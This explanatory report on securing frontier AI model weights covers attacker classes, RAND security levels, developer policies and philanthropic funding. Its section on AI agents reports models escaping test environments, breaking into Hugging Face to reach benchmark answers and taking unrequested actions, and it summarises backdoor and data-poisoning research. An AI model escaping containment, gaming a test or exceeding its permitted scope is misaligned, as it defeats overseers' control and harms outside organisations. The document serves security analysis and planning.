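An OC2 attacker has a better than 60 per cent chance of succeeding with two of the 38 vectors, an OC3 attacker with 13, an OC4 attacker with 18 and an OC5 attacker with 29. A top-priority state operation is little better at deceiving staff than criminals, who are already good at it. Its advantages are having many zero-days, getting into buildings and preparing agents years in advance. Some common defences work against one or two zero-days but fail against an attacker who has fifty. Chinese law gives the state a way to collect zero-days by requiring people who discover flaws to report them to the state before telling the software's maker.

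In these probabilities, an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many obstacles remain. They assume the victim is an average technology company with standard protections, so a better-defended developer should face lower odds, but a state can try repeatedly, which raises its overall chance of success. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers, but differed widely on espionage, physical attacks and what states can do, so the scores that matter most for the strongest attackers are the least certain. The scores also describe 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors, including all five that are specific to AI, as liable to change very rapidly.

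### When a conversation is enough

Overhearing a meeting or glimpsing a screen may be enough to steal an algorithmic insight, but it helps someone stealing model weights only with a smaller step, such as learning a password. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took this into account when they revised the list of attack vectors in July 2026. The revised list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories.

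They present six vectors as new. An adversary can watch or listen from outside a building, plant devices inside it, look over an employee's shoulder, draw information out of someone in conversation, learn it from a former employee, or poison a model's data so that the model later leaks secrets. The other 38 supposedly come from the earlier study, but the lists match only loosely. For example, password guessing is missing from the new list, and seduction was added without being marked as new.

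The mix of attack vectors has changed more than their number. The four categories covering software flaws, stolen credentials and ways through or around access controls fell from a combined 15 vectors to 10. Vectors involving human intelligence, physical access and access to data or networks rose from 15 to 25.

Elicitation, the intelligence term for drawing out information in conversation, works because the target doesn't notice it. An adversary might meet a researcher at a conference dinner and steer a seemingly friendly technical discussion towards a method the researcher's employer has not published. Researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their company considers secret. Monitoring systems can't detect elicitation because no files are moved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no documented case of it at an AI developer, which may mean that it is rare or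 that it leaves little trace.

Spying by looking at screens is better documented. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, published in 2016, testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of their attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. Listening devices can go undetected for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952.

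Experts rated several of the 44 attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, compromised software packages and former employees who talk, all of which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The evidence behind the ratings is modest. Twenty experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, gave yes-or-no judgements that the researchers converted into a five-point scale. Their top concern was consistently human intelligence (spying through people), but they had few public cases from AI companies to draw on.

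### Insiders, suppliers and saboteurs

Experts in both studies worried about insiders. A recruiter can trick an employee who would never knowingly help a hostile state by lying about who is asking and why. For example, RAND suggests that a recruiter could approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast with an invented scheme to slow it down. A recruiter can also ask for some small breach of the rules and then threaten to report it unless the employee does more. Some staff have emergency access that bypasses most of the defences, and they may work in legal departments and know little about security. Much of the risk comes from people who mean no harm but lose a laptop or reuse a password. Departing employees take knowledge with them, and may not realise that some of it is secret.

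A developer also depends on the security of its suppliers, including chip makers, cloud companies, office software providers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In the SolarWinds attack, one compromised supplier gave intruders a way into Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments, including the agency responsible for defending civilian networks. In the last week of 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, and stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, attackers of every class can tamper with open-source software, but compromising hardware is much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it requires physical access, a foothold in manufacturing or a long-running operation.

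Saboteurs can use many of the same routes as thieves, but they need to change files rather than remove them, so limits on outgoing data do not stop them. The intruders in Operation Aurora, a campaign to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies, also gained the ability to alter source code, according to a 2010 Wired article that RAND cites. Two experiments described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest what a saboteur could do to a model. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, models learned to insert security flaws into the code they wrote once the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Anthropic's researchers controlled the training, which an intruder normally would not. In a 2021 study, researchers only had to plant files in a coding assistant's training data. The assistant then recommended weak encryption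 in situations the researchers had chosen, with no drop in overall accuracy that might have revealed the tampering. Neither RAND study estimates which classes of attacker could do this to a frontier model.

### The record of known thefts

The International AI Safety Report found that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. In the best-known security incidents of the following summer, developers' own AI agents broke into other organisations, and the press accounts discussed below do not mention stolen weights.

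However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither case is known to have involved a break-in, but a developer loses control of its weights after a leak just as it would after a theft.

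The record of stolen trade secrets and code is longer. In 2022 Microsoft confirmed that Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, had stolen some of its source code. The group also accessed sensitive information at Samsung and at Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice announced an expanded indictment of a Chinese national who had worked for a major American technology company. Prosecutors accused him of uploading its proprietary technical information and leaving to start his own company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the case to illustrate the risk from former employees. In earlier cases, American authorities accused Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, of sending confidential material to China, and accused Huawei of using legitimate business with American companies to steal their secrets.

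These cases show that people steal from technology companies and that some of them want AI technology. They are not a fair sample of all thefts, because employees who copy files leave records and can face trial where they live, and groups such as Lapsus$ tend to attract attention. A group like that would probably have tried to sell a frontier model's weights or boasted about having them. No such group has done so, which is reasonable evidence that none has them.

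The lack of publicly reported thefts is much weaker evidence about states. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service has good reason to use its copy secretly. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Frontier models have interested governments for only a few years, so a state could already have stolen one without anyone outside the responsible agency knowing.

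A lack of public reports that states have stolen model weights is not evidence of hidden thefts either, since there could be no reports whether states had not tried, had failed, or had succeeded. Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's answers. They would have had little reason to do so if they already had Claude's weights, which is weak evidence that some Chinese companies, at least, do not have the weights of American models. But an intelligence service might have stolen the weights and not shared them. A donor funding better security must therefore judge the danger mainly from what attackers can do and what they have done to similar targets.

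### AI agents as a threat to their own developers

RAND's five classes assume that people plan and carry out attacks. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). The models ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reported that OpenAI had described it as "a highly isolated environment". Instead of solving the tasks, the models got onto the internet and broke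 into Hugging Face's systems, where the answers to the test were stored.

Three models took part in the attack, according to anonymous people familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released. Of the two unreleased models, one was more capable than Sol, and the other was misaligned and had not gone through some of the usual training. The sources said the attack took a few hours and would have taken a talented human hacker a couple of weeks. Because the sources are anonymous, these details are less certain than the ones OpenAI has confirmed.

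Other developers have had this problem too. In April 2026, Anthropic described a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then took further steps that nobody had asked for, Business Standard reported. In August, Mehammer (2026) reported in *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* that Meta's most advanced model for coding and agent tasks had apparently entered another company's systems and made changes there.

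None of this shows that an agent has tried to steal its own developer's weights. OpenAI had told its models to carry out attacks, and they continued outside the permitted area. But developers rely on the same kind of barrier that failed in July to keep their weights in. An agent that can cross such a barrier to reach another company might also be able to carry data across it.

Before the incident, securing a lab mostly meant keeping intruders out and watching employees. Developers now also have to treat their own models as possible intruders, especially during tests with the safeguards deliberately removed. Programmes against insider threats look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts, which an agent doesn't have. If the reported speed of the July attack is accurate, an agent can also do a great deal of damage before a person reads the first alert.

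The harm can also reach outsiders, because many AI developers rely on models and data from Hugging Face that an intruder there could have tampered with. The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found its supply chain intact. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this might slow research, and promised to monitor internal tests more closely. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said in the Reuters report republished by TechCentral that laboratories and government evaluators need to be able to contain such agents, monitor them and warn the people affected, but that this ability does not yet exist.

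Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said in the same article that his firm's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models. If he is right, outside attackers can use agents in the same way, and RAND will need to revise its classes. A lone professional with $10,000 belongs to OC2 because one person can do only a limited amount of work in a few weeks. With capable agents, that person might do work that RAND expected of a ten-member team, and a developer that has prepared only for OC2 would be less safe than it thinks.

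## Security levels and how well developers are protected today

RAND matched its five classes of attacker with five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should usually withstand the criminal syndicates and insiders of OC3. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures a system needs, including all those from the levels below. RAND assigned each defence against an attack vector to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably beyond OC3 but within reach of states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

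The benchmarks are guidance, and a developer may get the same protection by somewhat different means. But extra strength in one area cannot make up for a weakness in another. Excellent software security is no help if a stranger can walk into the data centre, or if someone has left a copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

### From SL1 to SL4

| Level | Model weights | Staff | Testing | Independent layers of defence |
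|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Kept inside the company, encrypted as far as practical | Basic training on joining | Internal reviews | None specified |
| SL2 | On servers only, with copies monitored | Regular compulsory training | Outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | None specified |
| SL3 | On dedicated machines, behind a restrictive interface | Insider threat programme | Elite outside team with access to designs and code | Two |
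| SL4 | In isolated storage, with a hardware cap on output | Occasional integrity tests | Attempts to steal the company's own weights | Four |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except in production | Supervision of everyone who enters | Active search for unknown flaws | Eight |

SL1 reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. A company meets much of SL1 by using modern devices and a reputable cloud provider. Its staff log in with two-factor authentication, and it updates its software fairly often. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because those that build their own are more likely to create new flaws than to fix old ones.

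To reach SL2, a company applies industry best practices throughout the organisation, so that attackers can't easily get in through a neglected mailbox or server. Staff use physical security keys for sensitive work, and guards control entry to the data centres. The company also moves the weights onto a limited number of monitored servers, a step that many later controls depend on. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

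A security team working towards SL3 assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company, a zero-day, or better knowledge of the system than the people who built it. The team therefore reduces the attack surface, the set of points an intruder could target. Researchers work with the weights through a program that allows only a few simple operations and makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The team also plants honeypots, decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch, and checks its suppliers, including the makers of the air conditioners.

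SL4 is meant to protect against ordinary operations by capable states, which may have many zero-days. At the most critical points, the developer builds restrictions into specialised hardware instead of trusting software or general-purpose hardware. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, should still work after an intruder has taken over the software. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption can't, by running programs in hardware-isolated areas that even the machine's operator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The developer also bans unauthorised devices, vets its investors and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

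The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. Supporters of the cap on outgoing data thought it very useful and nearly free of side effects, and critics thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

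The cap and the access limit appear to be among the cheaper ways to protect weights, so this disagreement matters to funders. A developer can follow the SL4 list faithfully and still not know whether doing so would keep out state attackers.

### What SL5 would take

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart". It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone could plausibly claim would thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It said that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that several items on the SL5 list did not exist. RAND had left out anything that needed novel research or might prove impossible, so the obstacles it described were mainly engineering, construction and staffing.

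At SL5, the developer keeps its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Even people allowed into the room cannot take large amounts of data out. Engineers cannot plug in outside devices to diagnose faults, so outages may last longer. Encryption keys have no recovery system, and the developer makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, because timing differences can reveal information about what a machine is doing. Protection must match US government requirements for its most sensitive classified material, and executives and key staff get personal protection.

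A company can make some security changes quickly, such as a new password policy, but it has to design data centres, order special hardware and vet staff years in advance. These measures are hard to add to a site that is already running. RAND expects some of the work to take years, probably with help from the national security community.

Isolation is hardest to reconcile with serving customers. RAND recommended developing a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. Lisa Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that it was still an open question in May 2025 whether inference could continue at all at SL5. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants to give American developers the option of SL5.

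She expects government methods to work poorly for AI companies. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and official clearance takes too long. Strict compartmentalisation would slow research more than a competitive company could accept, and few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She also thinks there is no time to move the hardware supply chain to the US. Developers would therefore need other controls to compensate, and a much simpler system for training models, since each added component gives attackers another target.

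Published estimates of the time required vary, partly because they measure different things. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Jeffrey Ladish concluded from RAND's interim report that the research and development might take as long as five years, until early 2029. He hoped this was wrong. Thiergart said her group's target was three years or less, which means May 2028 at the latest. She thought the main infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years, because human-level AI might arrive by then. She also thought the effort was probably starting three years late.

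Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would cost an AI company or division about a third of its total budget. He runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI, and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. He stressed that the figure was not well calibrated, so it is a weak basis for planning. If it is roughly right, a company that was the only one to reach SL5 would give its competitors a large advantage. Ladish did not expect commercial incentives to bring any company to SL5, but he thought they might be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies.

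### What Anthropic promises

Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. When Anthropic replaced its original policy, it explained that the policy had rested on if-then promises. If a model crossed a certain threshold of capability, for example in the science behind biological weapons, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights.

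Anthropic arranged these safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which have similar names to RAND's levels but different contents. It introduced ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). That same month, it narrowed what ASL-3 security had to cover. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but it now excluded sophisticated insiders in general and all state-compromised insiders, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a developer could satisfy ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

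The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. In the old version, Anthropic committed to reaching SL4, which it called the ASL-4 security standard, once its models became capable enough. It also implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report that the new version keeps existing protections but drops the pause commitment and moves SL4 into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

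Anthropic says it rewrote the rules because one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The old rules also gave Anthropic a motive to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, preferring an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

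Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out what the company will do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Three of its four thresholds directly concern the theft of model weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
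| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete research projects on extreme security, and log and analyse all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

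The fourth threshold concerns AI systems that could themselves sabotage the company's work. Anthropic promises to report on these models' abilities and how it monitors them, and it recommends that developers restrict what models can access inside the company.

For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that theft of the weights, even by attackers backed by top-tier states, would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects this to require security at roughly SL4. But RAND defines SL4 as protection against a state's ordinary operations, and a model that could replace a whole research staff would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic's recommendation may therefore be too weak for its stated purpose, unless the most capable states have agreed to rules that make them unlikely attackers, a possibility the policy allows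 for.

Anthropic has promised to delay developing and deploying a model at the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. It has also promised a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are better and the cost is comparable. Both promises can raise Anthropic's standard, but from a lower starting point than under its old policy, which set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors did less.

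### What developers say they have done

Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 security controls in October 2024 and said that many were already in place. No employee would have permanent, high-level access to the model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Computers would run only approved software. The company would plant fake weights to expose intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. Many of these measures also appear in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, and outsiders cannot judge from a list of controls how well the company runs them.

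Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a public list of goals on which the company reports its own progress. One goal was to explore "moonshot" security projects because, Anthropic said in May 2026, the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. That month it postponed the first results from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on more ordinary improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

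On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. Its engineers had built prototypes of the main workflows under extreme security and run work in them to find out how much productivity would suffer, though Anthropic gave no figure. They had also examined which systems would take longest to change before the company could work on a network cut off from the internet. Anthropic had begun to put some of the controls into regular use and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. This is real progress on the most doubtful part of SL5, but the engineers had not concentrated on equally strong physical security, so the prototypes are still a long way from a protected data centre.

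In a second project, Anthropic built a prototype to detect whether someone had substituted a tampered model. It checks whether the outputs of the company's live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault.

Some of the remaining work may come late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it has until 1 July 2027 to achieve "a strong majority" of a long list of ordinary security improvements. It expects these to harden its internal systems considerably. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical development work, and AI that searches them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security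 of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own and running more machines directly.

After the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI added controls that limit what a model can do from inside a test, which is only one part of protecting weights. OpenAI reported these controls itself, just as Anthropic reports its own progress.

### An independent rating

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has compared the promises of all twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each company on 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. It gives reasons and quotations from the company's framework for each score, so that readers can check the 780 judgements.

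Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The other ten companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The raters also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved technical problems.

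In this scheme, information security is a containment measure, along with other controls that keep a thief from taking a model or the model from copying itself out. Containment is part of a wider category, risk treatment, in which the median score was 21 per cent and the best available practices would have earned 54 per cent. Risk treatment also includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so these scores don't measure the security of model weights alone.

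The raters looked for each company to name a measurable sign that a model has become more dangerous and a measurable standard that its safeguards must then meet, and to promise to stop if it can't meet that standard. For the security of model weights, the sign might be a score on a biology test and the standard a certain RAND level. Stelling and colleagues often found promises to develop safeguards later instead, and phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about decisions as serious as a pause. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

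The scores rate written policies rather than security in practice, so a company's score could be much better or worse than its actual security. The raters acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement. Low scores are unsurprising for a young industry, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Anthropic was scored before it rewrote its policy in February, which removed some of the promises the raters were looking for and added new reports and goals.

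### What the law adds

Laws in the European Union and California have begun to make these voluntary frameworks mandatory. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The code has a chapter on safety and security.

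California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. Williams and Freund note that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and they name New York's RAISE Act as another law that built on the companies' frameworks.

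Fining a company for breaking its own rules makes its promises more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. For example, a company could replace a promise to keep its weights at SL4, which a regulator could test, with a promise to "take appropriate precautions", which a regulator could hardly test. The maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of a frontier model, so bad publicity may deter developers more. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, and the February rewrite of that policy did not by itself change its legal obligations.

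### Why outsiders have to guess

Developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic removes such details from the public version of its roadmap and shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern it. But outsiders can't tell whether the missing details describe strong defences or weaknesses.

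Even full access would not settle whether a real system meets a given security level. RAND calls that judgment difficult and even controversial, because circumstances differ and experts disagree. An assessor would have to examine offices, suppliers and staff as well as servers, since the weakest of them may determine the level.

Anthropic has accepted only limited outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether its security is good enough. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model at the automated-research threshold and important information has been redacted, or if the trust asks for a review. Anthropic recently promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and it plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments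 could support such access. These evaluators could test security claims if their remit includes this.

The companies' internal checks are also weak, at least as documented. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The remaining evidence is informed opinion. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. He had seen fast growth. Anthropic's security team, for example, had gone from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people. But he thought none of the companies could withstand even a moderately resourced state attack. Thiergart's estimate in May 2025, based on her dealings with the companies, was only slightly higher. She thought most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, a few might have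 begun on SL4, and some were much further behind.

Thiergart also mentioned that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own computers and laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, so at least one developer was apparently failing a basic requirement in 2025. Such details are more informative than an overall security level because they describe something that either happens or doesn't.

Both estimates are now old, and Anthropic has since reported progress against its own goals rather than RAND's benchmarks. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February rewrite, wrote that standards such as SL5 were still not possible, and in October the company had only prototypes of the isolated systems that SL5 requires. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the best-protected developers have most of SL3 and parts of SL4, and that others have less. A capable state that made breaching one of them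 a top priority would probably succeed.

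## Who funds this work, why, and with how much money

The obvious objection to this philanthropy is that frontier AI developers are rich and should pay for their own security. They would be the first to suffer from a theft, and they have far more money than the donors worried about one. Those donors could instead fund vaccines or alignment research.

The usual reason given for funding this work is that model theft is partly an externality, meaning that some of the harm falls on people other than the developer that decides how much to spend on preventing it. The developer would lose sales and perhaps its lead, but if criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital probably couldn't recover its losses from the developer. Even a carefully managed company will buy less security than society as a whole would want if it weighs the price of a security measure only against its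 own losses.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the argument works. A security measure costs a developer $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance that someone steals its best model by two percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and other people $100 billion.

The developer would expect to save 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million a year. The measure costs $300 million a year, so the developer declines. Society as a whole, including the developer, would expect to save 2 per cent of $105 billion, or $2.1 billion a year, for a net gain of $1.8 billion.

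Suppose a donor's $5 million grant raises the probability that the developer adopts the measure for a year by p. The grant's expected benefit is then p × $1.8 billion, so it breaks even when p is 5/1,800, or about 0.28 percentage points.

The donor cannot buy the measure outright, because the developer would want $200 million a year to cover its loss, forty times the $5 million grant. The grant has to give the developer a commercial reason to act. It could fund a design that does the same job for less than $100 million. It could also fund research behind a law that makes developers liable for more of the damage. If a theft then cost this developer over $15 billion, the original measure would be worth its full price. It would also be worth that price if a study showed that it cuts the risk by more than six points instead of two.

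Most of the real numbers are unknown. There is no public record of thefts from which to estimate a yearly probability, and RAND's experts could not agree on whether even a simple cap on outgoing data would help. The result also depends heavily on the assumed harm to other people. If that harm is $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the measure saves society exactly what it costs, so the grant has no net benefit. If it is $1 trillion, the grant breaks even at about 0.025 percentage points. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could reasonably choose either figure.

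The effect on adoption is just as uncertain and harder to check. No observer could tell whether a grant had raised the probability of adoption by the quarter of a percentage point needed to break even or not at all, so almost any applicant could claim to have done enough. Breaking even is also too low a standard for a donor with other good uses for the money. If the donor's usual grants produce $10 of benefit per dollar, this one has to raise the probability by 2.8 percentage points to match them.

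Developers themselves stand to lose a great deal from theft, so they will buy plenty of protection without help, and a donor who pays for that protection subsidizes their shareholders. A grant is worth making only for its additionality, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Outsiders find additionality hard to judge because developers keep their security plans secret.

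Governments could treat poor security as they treat pollution, by taxing it, forbidding it or making those responsible pay damages. Developers would then bear the expense, so an externality does not by itself call for charity. Grants make most sense for work that has to come before such rules, like finding out what they should require, and for work that helps every developer a little but gives none of them enough reason to pay for it.

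### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them, so both organisations list many of the same grants.

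According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Until early 2026, Coefficient Giving's public *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to proposals for protecting model weights. Technical AI governance was one of its six subjects, and the examples listed there included "cybersecurity for model weights". Another part of the call suggested rewards for people who find security flaws in AI systems.

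Applicants began with a short form meant to take an hour at most. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and a member of staff then investigated the grant. Staff looked for a plausible way the project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and for evidence that the applicant could manage it and make good decisions under uncertainty. They also considered the budget and whether the applicant had noticed how the project might fail or do harm. A first grant was typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and could be renewed if the project went well. The call discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims.

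Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 so its staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an insider's post about the change, explains that many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. Identifying a gap and recruiting someone to fill it takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and the organisation did not have enough staff for both.

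Coefficient Giving has also become less cautious. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It now helps to found organisations that it thinks should exist. This approach could suit security, where some work takes years and an early start matters. But a search by staff depends on what they already know, so it can overlook ideas that strangers would propose in response to a public call. In a subject as specialised as tamper-resistant hardware, staff without the right background could easily miss a good project.

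Funding for training has come through a separate channel. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a notice for grant seekers, describes a call for projects that bring new people into work on AI risk and lists information security among the fields that need them.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It organises the assessment of applications, and donors then pay for the grants. A regularly changing group of independent assessors recommends grants. The donors' priorities guide the assessors but do not bind them.

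In this procedure, called the S-process, each assessor estimates how much good more money would do for each applicant and at what point it would stop being useful. Software combines these estimates into a recommended sum for each applicant. Assessors therefore do not have to settle disagreements by vote, and an applicant that only one of them values highly can still receive money. A donor can also give more weight to the assessors he trusts. In the 2026 main round, for instance, Tallinn gave $34,000 to Security Level 5, while Moskovitz gave it $405,000.

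The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated that donors would distribute $14 million to $28 million in its funding round, and now expects $63.64 million. Moskovitz's money accounts for part of the increase. The fund has also advertised a prize for developers that inspect one another's security.

Tallinn's priorities include controls built into AI hardware, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who gives money in the field. This probably explains why the fund has supported so much work on chips. In 2024 it held a separate round for devices that would enforce rules on how a chip may be used. Tallinn, the investor Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, gave the round $4.1 million in total. Nearly all the fund's grants are general support, which recipients can spend as they see fit. Recipients like this freedom,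 but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the money went to security.

### Smaller funders

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has had a grant programme for securing frontier AI systems. Its *Request for Proposals* covers technology including tools that search for software flaws, mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended, and isolated computing environments that keep tamper-proof records. Staff review applications every quarter and send the good ones to technical advisers. Grants usually range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, and companies can apply if they explain why they need charitable funding.

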